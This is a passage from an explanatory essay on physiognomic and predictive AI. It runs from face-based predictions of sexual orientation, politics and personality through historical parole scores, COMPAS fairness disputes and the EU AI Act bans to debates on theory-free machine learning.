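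| Twenty-five coloured squares, Leuner | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Predictions from the coloured squares were as accurate as those from detailed measurements of the face. When Leuner reduced each picture to a single colour, predictions were barely better than chance, so the useful information lay in how colour varied across the picture. He noticed that straight women and gay men had brighter faces on average, but could not tell whether this came from skin, make-up, lighting or the camera. These results show that a model can score well on such photographs without any information about the shape of the face, though they do not show that VGGFace relied on colour.

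Leuner's results answer the objection that the original finding was a fluke or applied only to white Americans, but they give less support to an explanation based on bone structure. Wang and Kosinski's model did better for men, while Leuner's did better for women. The outline of the face was among the most informative features in the first study and among the least informative in the second. If hormones before birth shaped the jaw, it should have been informative in both. Leuner suggested that his data included some straight transgender women, which might explain the higher score for women but not the change in the ranking of features.

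He tested several of the cultural explanations directly:

- **Facial hair.** Fifty-seven per cent of the straight men had it, compared with 44 per cent of the gay men. When Leuner balanced the groups so that half of each had facial hair, the AUC for men hardly changed, at 0.67.
- **Glasses.** Balancing the men for glasses also made little difference, but gay and straight men had worn them equally often to begin with. Among women, 20 per cent of lesbians and 4 per cent of straight women wore glasses, and Leuner had too few straight women with glasses to run the test.
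- **Make-up.** Leuner did not test it separately and recommended that others do so.
- **Camera angle.** The correlation between sexual orientation and how far the face pointed up or down was 0.03 for men and 0.10 for women. Tilting the head towards one shoulder had a correlation of 0.16 with orientation among men.

Leuner concluded that the angle of the head was not correlated with sexual orientation, but a small correlation can matter when the model is only modestly accurate. If tilt follows a bell curve in each group, a correlation of 0.16 would identify the gay man in a random pair of one gay and one straight man about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for VGGFace. Sideways tilt does not change the distances between points on the face, so it cannot explain the predictions based on those distances. The up-and-down angle could explain them, but it differed very little between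 gay and straight men. Leuner had already discarded photographs with steep angles, which would have weakened any correlation.

He also ran the models on six photographs of Agüera y Arcas and his co-authors, who had each posed once to look stereotypically gay and once stereotypically straight. Each model made the same prediction for both photographs of the same person. This counts against the idea that a pair of glasses is enough to change the prediction, but three people are too few to show much more.

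The replication's photographs introduced a new problem. Every straight person came from one dating site, while about nine in ten of the gay people's photographs that Leuner downloaded came from two others, one for gay men and one for lesbians. Leuner pointed out that the sites might compress images differently and that a model could detect the difference. He could have tested for this by comparing gay and straight people within the first site, where he had originally found nearly 17,000 photographs of gay people. Bowyer and colleagues found the same problem with photograph sources in Hashemi and Hall's study of mugshots.

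Other objections concerned the categories. Both studies left out bisexual people, and Stanford's Center for Internet and Society criticised Wang and Kosinski for including only white people who were gay or straight. Leuner summarises criticisms by the statistician Andrew Gelman and two colleagues, who proposed that such a model should also be able to answer "uncertain". Leaving people out limits what the studies can claim about those people, but the photographs of the two groups they included still differed.

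### The privacy warning

Kosinski and Wang regard the cause of the difference as secondary. They describe their work as a warning that companies and governments, which already hold billions of photographs, could use ordinary face-recognition software to expose people's sexual orientation. They say they were "terrified" by the results and hesitated to publish them, and that they used only widely available tools to avoid helping anyone who wanted to invade people's privacy. They argue that even if grooming, lifestyle and fashion explained all of the difference, gay people might be no safer, because many such choices are unconscious and hard to change.

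Even if the correlation between facial photographs and sexual orientation has a cultural explanation, it can still be used to expose people. Leuner shares this concern and notes that at least eight countries punish homosexuality or homosexual acts with death. Agüera y Arcas and his co-authors also accept that there is a threat to privacy, though they see mass surveillance as the main problem.

The cause still matters because it determines where the prediction will work. The people on the dating sites were openly looking for partners and had chosen their own pictures. A man hiding his sexuality from the police has reason to present himself differently, and a passport photograph would remove the baseball cap, the low camera angle and any traces of the website. Kosinski and Wang tested their model on Facebook pictures of openly gay men and found similar accuracy, but those men had also chosen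 how to present themselves. In one earlier study, people correctly identified gay men 58 per cent of the time from Facebook pictures the men had posted themselves, but only 52 per cent of the time from pictures posted by friends.

If the model depends on self-presentation, it might fail to detect the people in most danger. It could still hurt them, and straight people too, if an official trusted its wrong predictions. Todorov worried that even discussing such methods might encourage repressive governments to try them.

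Kosinski and Wang also defend part of physiognomy. They argue that modern research supports its "main claim", that faces display character to some extent, though they agree that physiognomists relied on superstition, anecdotes and racist theories, and could not judge character accurately. Whether the dating photographs support this claim depends on whether makeup and camera angle count as part of the face. Eyeshadow and a raised camera can reveal something about a person, but physiognomists claimed to read the form of the face itself. To test that, researchers would have to control how people present themselves.

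### Political orientation in controlled photographs

In 2021 Kosinski used the profile pictures of a million people to predict whether they were liberal or conservative, with an AUC of 0.72, but they had chosen the pictures themselves. *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images* (Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang, 2024) instead used photographs of 591 people, mostly students, taken in a laboratory at an American private university.

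The participants wore black T-shirts, removed their jewellery and make-up, shaved off facial hair and pulled back their hair. They sat at a fixed distance from the camera, breathed out slowly and relaxed their faces. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis chose the best picture of each person and cropped it to the face. These precautions ruled out most of the explanations critics had offered for the results from the dating photographs.

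Participants had already answered five questions about how they voted and how liberal or conservative they were. The researchers adjusted the answers for age, gender and ethnicity, so that the model could not succeed simply by recognising women, who were more liberal on average. A face-recognition network turned each photograph into 256 numbers, from which the researchers predicted each person's politics using a formula fitted to the other 590 people. The predictions correlated with the adjusted answers at 0.22.

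Kosinski and his co-authors compare this with a correlation of 0.20 between job interviews and later performance. A more direct measure is how often the model would correctly identify the more liberal of two people. If predictions and answers follow a joint bell curve, the chance is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation and the angle is in radians. For r = 0.22 this is 57 per cent, against 50 per cent for guessing. By Galton's formula, people with the same predicted score would still differ in their politics about 98 per cent as much as people in general.

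According to the abstract, human raters did almost as well, with a correlation of 0.21, but this figure depends heavily on how many ratings were averaged. Each rater saw five faces, and the researchers averaged each face's ratings. With one rating per face, the correlation was 0.02. It reached 0.21 with 11 ratings, for the 145 faces that had that many, then fell to 0.16 with 12 and 0.02 with 13. Averaging 11 independent ratings can raise a correlation of 0.02 to at most 0.07 (0.02 times the square root of 11), so much of the peak probably came from chance or from which faces happened to have enough ratings.

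The model's own result has better support. The researchers applied a version of the model to official photographs of 3,401 politicians in the United States, Britain and Canada, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.13 with party. The correlation was positive in each country, among men and women, and among smiling and unsmiling faces. Other photographers took these pictures, so a quirk of the Stanford team's laboratory could not have produced the correlation.

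However, Kosinski and colleagues acknowledge that differences between politicians' faces may reflect voters' preferences, since conservative voters may choose candidates who look conservative. This could make a real difference between ordinary liberals and conservatives larger among politicians, or create one that exists only among politicians.

The size of the lower face was the only measured feature clearly related to politics. It tended to be smaller in liberals, with a correlation of −0.14. The average liberal face also had its nose and lips slightly lower in the picture. Lowering the chin a little would have a similar effect, so liberals and conservatives may have held their heads differently.

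The researchers had tried to prevent this by telling people to keep the chin at a right angle to the body and checking that both ears looked the same size. They also averaged each face with its mirror image, which cancels left-right differences but not up-down ones. They concede that head position "might have played some role", but think the effect was small, because head position correlated only 0.10 with politics in the uncontrolled photographs of 2021.

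The study reports no measurement of the up-and-down angle of the head in the laboratory photographs, so head tilt remains a plausible but untested objection. A correlation of 0.10 would account for about a fifth of the variation that the model explained, so tilt would have to matter more in the laboratory than in ordinary pictures to explain the whole result. Three-dimensional scans, which the researchers recommend, could distinguish a small chin from a lowered one.

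Kosinski and his co-authors also describe three ways faces and politics might be connected. People may treat someone with a large jaw as dominant until he becomes so. A third factor, such as genes or family income, may affect both the face and political views. Political temperament may change the face, for instance through diet, alcohol or years of smiling. They argue that with so many possible connections, it would be extraordinary if there were no link.

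This partly answers Lichtenberg's complaint that physiognomists could not explain how a nose and a vice were connected. But a list of possible routes does not show which ones operate or how strong they are, and some could cancel each other out. The genetic argument is also incomplete. According to the cited twin studies, genes account for more than half of the variation in both facial features and political orientation, but entirely different genes could be responsible for each.

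### From faces to personality scores

Personality is harder to label than party membership. Psychologists commonly use questionnaires to measure the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and unstable moods). For *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images* (2020), Kachur, Osin and colleagues asked 12,447 volunteers to complete such a questionnaire and upload photographs of themselves. They trained neural networks on the 31,367 pictures, with separate models for men and women. Several of the researchers worked for companies, including BestFitMe.

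The predictions correlated with the volunteers' own answers at 0.14 to 0.36, depending on the trait and the volunteers' sex. By the same formula as before, the predictions would order a random pair of volunteers correctly 54 to 62 per cent of the time. For comparison, people's ratings of their own personality typically correlate at 0.30 to 0.41 with ratings by colleagues and others who know them.

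Kachur and his co-authors claimed to have avoided the unreliability of human raters, but Andrews and colleagues point out that the labels still came from people rating themselves. The volunteers also chose their own photographs, so a sociable person might have uploaded a livelier picture. Kachur's team suggested a possible biological basis for the association, but self-chosen photographs are no better than dating profiles for separating biology from self-presentation.

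### The faces and careers of MBA graduates

The finance researchers Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues used an updated version of this model, trained on 128,453 people, in *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025). They applied it to the LinkedIn photographs of 96,909 people who had earned MBAs from leading American business schools between 2000 and 2023, and compared the resulting scores, which they called the "Photo Big 5", with those people's careers. Katherine Blackford, who sold character analysis to employers a century earlier, made no comparison on this scale.

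For each outcome, they used regression to estimate how strongly each of the five scores predicted it. They combined the scores accordingly and compared the fifth of graduates with the most "desirable" combination to the fifth with the least desirable. The main results were:

| Difference between top and bottom fifths | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Business school ranking, with controls | 7.3% | 17.3% |
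| Pay in first job, personality scores alone | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| Pay in first job, with controls | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| Pay growth over five years | 2.2% | 2.4% |

The controls for pay included race, age, business school and facial attractiveness as rated by another program. The gap in first pay between white and Black graduates was 3.5 per cent for men and 7.3 per cent for women. For men, the personality gap was larger, at 4.3 per cent of average first pay, or about $6,700. This was still small compared with the overall variation in men's pay, which ranged from about $89,000 to $179,000 for the middle half of the group. The researchers stress that most of the variation remains unexplained.

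The pay figures are also estimates. Revelio Labs, the company that supplied the LinkedIn data, calculated them from job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. Two graduates who matched on all of these would have much the same estimated pay, even if one had negotiated a far better salary. The study can therefore show which jobs people with certain scores tend to hold, but little about differences in pay within those jobs.

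Guenzel and colleagues allowed for blur, glasses, smiles and signs of digital editing in the photographs. The scores were stable whether the same person smiled or kept a neutral face in laboratory pictures. For some graduates, scores from business-school directory photographs agreed closely with scores from LinkedIn photographs taken on average eight years later. The scores had little relation to grades or admission tests, so they were not simply another measure of academic ability.

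These checks suggest that the scores capture something fairly lasting about a face or the way a person poses. They do not establish that the scores measure personality, because the main analysis had no personality questionnaires from the graduates. Even in the earlier volunteer sample, correlations of 0.14 to 0.36 mean that the predictions shared only 2 to 13 per cent of their variation with the questionnaire answers.

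The best evidence that the scores reflect personality is that their correlations resemble earlier findings from questionnaires. Conscientiousness correlated with attending a higher-ranked school and extraversion with a lower-ranked one, much as in previous research on academic performance. Extraversion was the strongest positive predictor of first pay. The match was less clear for agreeableness, which predicted a higher-ranked school for men and a lower-ranked one for women.

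Employers' reactions to faces could also explain part of the link with careers, just as judges' reactions could explain part of a link between faces and convictions. Adjusting for attractiveness removes only one such preference, and the researchers did not study how others perceive a person's personality. Giving the graduates a personality questionnaire would help to separate the effect of their personality from that of employers' reactions.

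In the study's 2025 abstract, the researchers called the scores "suitable for wide adoption in academic research and hiring processes", partly because applicants would find them harder to fake than questionnaire answers. *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quoted this passage, and its author was "impressed" by the paper. Yet in their introduction the researchers wrote that nobody should read the work as advocacy for using such technology to screen applicants. They called it statistical discrimination "in its most fundamental form", because it judges people by features they can hardly change.

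They thought an employer could adjust the software to produce equal results for different races and sexes, but that this would not settle the harder question of whether it is ethical, among white men applying for the same job, to reject those whose faces predict a less desirable personality. They also warned that people would have less reason to improve their character if the improvement did not show in their faces.

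Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) dropped the phrase about adoption in hiring from the abstract of a newer version of their paper, and described industry's growing use of such scores as an ethical concern. They also reported that graduates tend to enter occupations that value their predicted traits, and earn more when those traits fit the work. This pattern would be expected if the scores measure personality, but it could also arise if employers in sales prefer people who look outgoing and employers in finance prefer people who look careful.

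## Predicting behaviour from records, from parole tables to today's bans

Most of the studies described so far relied on bodies or photographs, but parole boards had prisoners' files and could also find out what a prisoner did after his release. In 1928 Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, used such files to estimate which prisoners would break the conditions of their parole, a supervised release before the end of a sentence. Courts and prisons now use computerised scores that also predict behaviour from records.

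In 1926 inmates escaping from an Illinois prison murdered a deputy warden, and police found letters in his office showing that he and other officials had been selling parole. According to Stevenson and Cox's *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (2026), the governor then appointed a commission to review the parole system, and Burgess developed his score for its report.

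### Twenty-one factors, one point each

Burgess examined the files of 3,000 parolees, 1,000 from each of three Illinois institutions. He sorted the parolees by 21 factors, including offence, age, criminal record and conduct in prison, and calculated how many in each category had violated parole. Vold's *Prediction Methods and Parole* (1931) reprints some of the results for Joliet prison, where the average violation rate was 28.4 per cent. The rate was 12.2 per cent for men who had worked regularly, 24.3 for irregular workers, 30.3 for casual workers and 44.4 for men with no work record.

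A man earned one point for each factor on which he fell into a category with a below-average violation rate. Take an invented Joliet prisoner who had worked irregularly. Since 24.3 is below 28.4, he gets a point. He is married and has no previous convictions, which were both good signs, so he gets two more. He has broken prison rules and his file describes him as a "ne'er-do-well". Suppose both categories had above-average violation rates, so he gets nothing for either. If he earns seven points from the other 16 factors, his total is ten. The table shows what happened to the Joliet men with each score, with the number of violators worked out from the rates that Vold reprints:

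| Points | Men | Violators | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 3 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 16 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 25 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 30 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 126 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 57 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 19 | 76.0% |

The invented prisoner's estimated risk is therefore 34.1 per cent. If his file had called him a "farm boy" instead, and farm boys had a below-average rate, he would have had 11 points and a risk of 22.7 per cent.

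The score ranked the men well for such simple arithmetic. The Joliet figures imply an AUC of about 0.79, close to the 0.81 that Wang and Kosinski reported for predicting men's sexual orientation from one photograph. But Burgess used the same men to decide which categories earned points and to calculate the violation rates, so the score looks better than it would on new prisoners.

Good ranking also left most individual cases uncertain. Predicting success for all 1,000 Joliet men would have been wrong in 285 cases. Predicting failure for the 110 men with six points or fewer, and success for the rest, would still have been wrong in 243. The score removed only 15 per cent of the errors because most men had middling scores and were more likely to succeed than fail.

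### Hobos, gangsters and farm boys

Several of Burgess's factors recorded somebody's opinion. The categories of "social type" included farm boy, recent immigrant, gangster, drunkard, hobo and "mean citizen". Vold pointed out that one man could be several of these at once, and doubted that a second person would classify 1,000 cases as Burgess had. Burgess also included nationality or race, "mental age", a psychiatrist's opinion of the prisoner's personality, and the type of neighbourhood, for which his private notes list "negro neighborhoods" as a category.

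His colleagues went further. Clark Tibbitts, who had helped with the study, built a similar score in 1931 from "white marks" and "black marks", in which being Black counted as a black mark. Ferris Laune, the first actuary in the Illinois prisons, worked with an inmate on a list of warning signs that included stupidity, which they proposed to judge by a different standard for each race.

Stevenson and Cox connect this work to the eugenic idea that some criminals are inherently defective. Burgess belonged to the American Eugenics Society, although he wrote mainly about the social causes of crime. Stevenson and Cox point out that his score contained almost nothing about how a man had changed in prison, apart from his punishment record, and they conclude that it measured a fixed tendency to crime rather than reform.

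That is a reasonable account of how officials might have understood the score, but it isn't the only way to interpret the numbers. Stevenson and Cox themselves give the example of a starving person left alone with somebody else's sandwich. The risk of theft is high, but it comes from the situation, and a meal would remove it. Similarly, a poor work record could reflect a man's character or a shortage of jobs where he lived. Stevenson and Cox conclude that the history does not automatically make it wrong to use risk scores today.

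### How the parole tables held up

Burgess's method had three advantages over Lombroso's. It predicted a defined outcome, parole violation. Burgess had records of what the men did after release, whereas Lombroso usually knew about the crime before he classified the criminal. Burgess also published the failure rate for each score, so other researchers could check whether the rates held for new prisoners.

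Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, describes a test in which Barkev Sanders built a table from 5,683 federal prisoners released in the year to June 1934. Violation rates in this group changed steadily with the score, but the pattern became erratic when he applied the same scoring to 2,838 prisoners released over the next six months. In Illinois, Michael Hakeem checked a table published in 1938 against 1,108 later parolees and found that they violated parole less often than predicted at every level of risk.

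The tables also reduced errors only slightly. Lloyd Ohlin and Otis Duncan examined 22 published tables and found that using them instead of the overall violation rate cut errors by an average of 16 per cent, about the same as in the Joliet example. In 1934 Laune asked inmates for their hunches about 150 fellow prisoners. By 1950 researchers could check 110 of these cases, and the hunches proved slightly less accurate than Burgess's method.

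These results are disappointing, but Lombroso's supporters never put his theory to this kind of test. Ohlin responded by updating the Illinois table each year and showed that 12 factors worked as well as 21.

Burgess was more optimistic. Illinois had adopted the method in 1933. In *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, Burgess (1936) reported that violations at one institution were 18.8 per cent below expectation, even after allowing for the parole board's choice of safer prisoners. He credited this partly to prediction and partly to better supervision and more efficient policing. He could not separate these causes because he had no comparison group of similar prisoners released without scores. He warned the board against using the scores "too mechanically", and the board also read psychiatric reports and heard from the prisoner.

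### What a parole violation records

Burgess's outcome, like Lombroso's lists of convicts, partly recorded what officials did. A man who broke the law without his parole officer finding out counted as a success, while one who broke a parole rule could count as a failure without having committed a crime. About two in five of the Joliet violations were minor.

The proportion of parolees who appeared to reform could depend heavily on the outcome measured. In 1915 Robert Gault found that 18 states had reported only 17.4 per cent of their parolees as violators, and concluded that about 80 per cent became law-abiding. Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck later traced 510 men from a Massachusetts reformatory for five years after their parole and found that about 80 per cent had not reformed. The groups were different, but Vold thought the Gluecks had far better information, since the official reports did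 not cover what men did after parole or in other states.

A prediction could also affect the outcome it predicted. Illinois gave parole officers each man's estimated risk, and Burgess wanted them to help the men with poor scores prove the prediction wrong. But an officer who expected trouble might instead have watched those men more closely and caught more violations, which would have made the scores seem more accurate.

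### Risk scores in court

American courts now use risk scores for bail and sentencing as well as parole. *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category* (Harcourt, 2003) shows that the factors used for prediction narrowed over the twentieth century, from family and neighbourhood towards the offence and previous crimes. This removed insulting labels such as "ne'er-do-well", but a criminal record depends partly on where police patrol and whom they arrest. *Risk as a Proxy for Race* (Harcourt, 2015) argues that the harm to racial justice outweighs the political advantage of using scores to justify releasing prisoners.

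Courts have also used the scores in ways their makers did not intend. Collins (2018), in *Punishing Risk*, reports that the creators of such tools explicitly warned that they had not designed them for deciding whether to imprison someone or for how long.

The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a risk score sold by Northpointe. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined its use in Broward County, Florida. It found that 45 per cent of Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years had been rated medium or high risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe replied that the score's warnings were about equally reliable for both groups. Third Bit's *Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2026) explains that better data could not have resolved the disagreement, because both sides could be right.

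For example, two hypothetical groups of 1,000 defendants have different rearrest rates. In both groups, the score flags 60 per cent of the people whom police later rearrest, and 60 per cent of the people it flags are rearrested.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 500 | 300 |
| Not rearrested | 500 | 700 |
| Flagged and rearrested | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged but not rearrested | 200 | 120 |
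| Share of those not rearrested who were flagged | 40% | 17% |

The warnings are equally reliable for both groups, but a person in group A who stays out of trouble is more than twice as likely to get one as a person in the other group who does the same. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved that when rearrest rates differ between groups, an imperfect score with equally reliable warnings cannot also match both error rates across the groups: how often it flags people who are not rearrested, and how often it misses people who are.

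Third Bit attributes the different rates in Broward County to uneven law enforcement. The proof holds whatever the cause, but the cause affects how to interpret the score. If police arrest more people in group A for the same conduct, the score predicts police activity as well as crime.

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS's predictions of reoffending in Broward County were correct about 65 per cent of the time, and that a simpler formula using only age and the number of previous convictions did equally well.

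### Britain's homicide prediction project

In England and Wales, prison and probation staff have used the Offender Assessment System (OASys) since 2001. Statewatch's *UK over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system* gives figures that the campaign group obtained from the government. The Ministry of Justice's own research found that the scores predicted reoffending less accurately for Black offenders than for white ones. Lower accuracy does not by itself show whether Black offenders' scores were too high or too low. The government planned to replace OASys with a new tool in 2026.

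In April 2025 the group revealed that the ministry had also been studying whether it could predict who would kill. Statewatch's *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system* draws on official documents about the project, which began in January 2023. Greater Manchester Police had agreed to share data on 100,000 to 500,000 people, and its records covered victims and missing people as well as suspects. The ministry expected "health markers", such as mental health, addiction and self-harm, to have "significant predictive power".

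According to DIGIT, the government said the project was only research and renamed it "sharing data to improve risk assessment". Officials told the *Guardian* that they had used data only on people with at least one conviction. But the documents refer to the system's "future operationalisation", so at least some of the people involved were thinking about practical use.

Homicide is so rare that even a very good model would mostly flag people who will never kill. Suppose 50 of 500,000 people in a database will kill somebody in the next year, roughly ten times the national rate. A model that correctly identified 90 per cent of them and cleared 90 per cent of everybody else would flag 45 future killers and 49,995 other people. About one flagged person in 1,100 would kill. That might justify offering extra help, if the help were harmless, but it would be a very weak reason to detain anyone.

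### How predictable are lives?

The Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, tested on a large scale whether better data and newer methods could do much more than Burgess's points. The organisers gave 160 research teams data on 4,242 American families, with almost 13,000 variables covering each child's life from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers held back some of the answers to score the predictions.

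The best models explained only about 20 per cent of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5 per cent for the other four outcomes. Even for grades, a model this accurate would pick the pupil with the higher grades from a random pair only about 65 times in 100. A simple model with four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well.

To find out why, Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for a study published in 2024. Some lives had changed because of events after the last survey, which could not have been in any model's data. In other cases the surveys had missed something important, or there were too few similar families for a model to learn a complicated pattern. More data could help with the last two problems but not the first.

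In a study published in 2023, a Danish team led by Germans Savcisens used far more data, training a model called life2vec on national records of jobs, income and health. The model treated each life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats text as a sequence of words. On the study's main measure, it was about 11 per cent better than the next-best method at predicting which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. This shows that large, detailed records can improve predictions. But illness often appears in medical records long before death, while a fight or a theft may have no such warning, so the result is little guide to how well a similar model would predict crime.

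The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has called predictions of social outcomes such as reoffending and job performance "fundamentally dubious". Stark and Hutson (2022), in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, quote him to support their argument against systems that infer character or prospects from people's appearance or behaviour. They add that such systems are "no better at prediction than random number generators or hand-coded scoring". Those are very different standards, because Burgess scored prisoners by hand and did much better than chance, though not well enough to be confident about most individuals.

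### Emotion recognition and job interviews

Some companies claim to predict behaviour from expressions and movements instead of records. Lichtenberg would have used the term "pathognomy" for reading passing emotions. A hiring product goes further if it treats a candidate's expression during one interview as evidence of how they will behave for years.

Even the first step, inferring emotion from a face, is uncertain. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the research on facial expressions and emotion. They found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but only about 30 per cent of the time, and that they also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. If a candidate were angry for 10 per cent of an interview, and scowled for 30 per cent of that time and 10 per cent of the rest, only a quarter of the scowling would come from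 anger. Stark and Hutson summarise the review as showing that nobody can judge emotion just by looking at a face. That is true of confident judgements about individuals, but the review did find a weak connection between expression and emotion.

Other researchers see a stronger link between expressions and feelings. In 2021 Alan Cowen and colleagues used a neural network to analyse six million videos from 144 countries. They found that 16 kinds of expression tended to occur in similar situations around the world, such as weddings or sporting events. But the network was trained on people's judgements of expressions, and the researchers did not know what anyone in the videos felt. The study supports the idea that expressions have common social meanings, but that is not enough to read a particular candidate's feelings.

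The American company HireVue sold employers software that scored video interviews partly by facial movements. In January 2021 it announced that it had dropped this feature, saying that the visual analysis no longer added significant value to its analysis of candidates' words. The same year, reporters at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested personality software from a Munich company, Retorio. An actress's scores changed when she put on glasses or a headscarf. Adding a bookshelf to the background of a video also changed the result, so the scores evidently depended on something other than personality.

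The Israeli security company Faception offered to identify terrorists, paedophiles and people with a high IQ from their faces alone. Its product is closer to Lombroso's method than to Burgess's, because it treats criminality as visible in a person's features.

### The European Union's bans

Stark and Hutson want lawmakers to ban all such systems. The European Union has banned some of them, in Article 5 of its AI Act of 2024. Three of the original eight bans apply directly to the methods described here:

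| Banned | Exception |
|---|---|
| Predicting the risk that a person will commit a crime, based solely on profiling or on assessing personality traits and characteristics | Supporting a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime that already rests on objective, verifiable facts |
| Inferring emotions from biometric data at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
| Using biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data, and some categorisation by law enforcement |

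The word "solely" limits the first ban. Police could not use a network like Wu and Zhang's to call a man a likely criminal from his face alone. But an agency could argue that the ban does not cover a score that combines a profile with verified facts about a person's conduct. The Act does not cover the British systems because the United Kingdom has left the EU.

The second ban covers job applicants as well as employees, according to guidelines that the European Commission published in February 2025. It does not stop a shop from analysing its customers' emotions. It also does not cover emotions inferred from written text alone, because text is not biometric data.

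The third ban would prevent a company from using a model like Wang and Kosinski's to identify gay people, although the Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. The ban does not cover inferences about personality, so an employer who used the "Photo Big 5" to choose between applicants would probably not break it, even though the method infers character from a face.

These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) found no reports of formal enforcement action under them as of April 2026. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left them in force and added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The two new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide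 from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

The same amendment delayed the rules for many systems that the Act permits but classes as high-risk. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education and law enforcement among the areas affected. The high-risk category includes software for selecting job applicants and police tools that assess the risk of reoffending without relying solely on profiling. Providers of these systems now have until 2 December 2027, 16 months longer than originally planned, to meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight.

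## Whether prediction from data can do without theory

Burgess scored prisoners without a theory of why men break parole, and the life2vec model predicted deaths without specifying what causes them. In *The End of Theory* (2008), Chris Anderson, editor in chief of *Wired*, proposed that all science could work this way.

Anderson argued that scientists had relied on models because they had no alternative, and that every model simplifies. His examples were Newton's physics, which fails at the scale of atoms, and the schoolbook account of dominant and recessive genes, which he considered even cruder. With enough data, he wrote, "the numbers speak for themselves" and "correlation is enough", so researchers could stop forming hypotheses and let algorithms search for patterns.

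Anderson's main examples were Google, which ranked web pages by counting the links to them, and the biologist Craig Venter, who sequenced DNA from seawater and air. When Venter found a sequence unlike any in the database, he could infer a new species without knowing what it looked like or how it lived. Both examples depend on more theory than Anderson acknowledged. Counting links works only if people tend to link to pages they find useful. An unfamiliar sequence suggests a new species only to someone who already knows that organisms inherit DNA and that species differ in it.

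Anderson also quoted Peter Norvig, Google's research director, as saying that people could increasingly succeed without models. In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, Norvig wrote that he had never said this, and that he disagreed with it and considered it "a silly statement". He thought large datasets allowed new kinds of model, especially for subjects as messy as human behaviour, where nobody should expect an equation as simple as Newton's.

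Another machine-learning researcher, Fernando Pereira, replied in a blog post that borrowed Anderson's title, *The End of Theory* (2008). He wrote that without constraints in the statistical models, the patterns "would be mere coincidences". A table of 1,000 unrelated measurements contains 499,500 pairs of measurements, so a test that gives a false alarm one time in 1,000 would flag about 500 of them. Adding more people to the table shrinks these chance correlations towards zero, which is an advantage of large datasets. It does not remove the effect of confounders, such as the workplace in the invented firm.

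### Milder versions of the claim

Few scientists would go as far as Anderson, and he may not have fully believed his own claim. According to Norvig, Anderson later said, "I was going for a reaction." The philosopher Mel Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, collects more moderate statements. In 2019 the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute described the standard use of machine learning in science as a search for hidden patterns "without taking into account anything about where the data came from".

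Some philosophers agree that machine learning is unusually free of theory. Srećković, Berber and Filipović call it "theory-agnostic", because its users make no prior assumptions about the mechanism they are studying. Florian Boge argues that people who write a computer simulation start with a conception of what they want to simulate, while people who train a neural network start with a conception of the data. Mieke Boon also thinks no theory goes into machine learning, but concludes that it therefore cannot replace science, because nobody can learn anything meaningful about the world from an opaque model of data.

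The "theory-free ideal" is Andrews's name for the belief that science should minimise or even eliminate theory, meaning any prior knowledge or conception of the thing under study. A more sensible rule is that researchers should not let their expectations decide the result. Galton would have done better to follow that rule when he rearranged convicts' portraits until "natural classes" appeared.

### Andrews's reply

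The reply to these claims starts with the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who pointed out that no number of past sunrises makes it certain that the sun will rise tomorrow. Anyone who expects it to rise is assuming that the future will resemble the past. Inference from observed cases to unobserved ones is called induction, and Andrews points out that machine learning is a form of it. Someone who trains a network on labelled photographs and applies it to new ones must similarly assume that the new photographs will resemble the old ones.

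Norvig gives the example of a coin that lands heads 513 times in 1,000 flips. A person might predict a 51.3 per cent chance of heads on the next flip. That prediction assumes that the coin will behave as before and that the result does not depend on the price of gold.

How far we can generalize from an observation also depends on the subject. A chemist who melts one pure sample of a metal can predict the melting point of the next, but one man's weight is a poor guide to another's. One sample is enough for the chemist because of what people already know about metals. Andrews cites the philosopher John Norton for the general principle that facts about a particular subject justify an induction, and that no universal rule can.

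People also select and name the data before training begins. Nobody can measure everything, so someone decides what to record, in how much detail, and which cases count as examples of the same thing. A grid of numbers does not refer to a face or a crime until a person interprets it that way.

Modellers then choose how to turn a question into a prediction task, which label will stand for the answer and which family of models to search. They also define the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are and that training is designed to reduce. If the loss gives two kinds of mistake equal weight, the model is trained as if they were equally bad.

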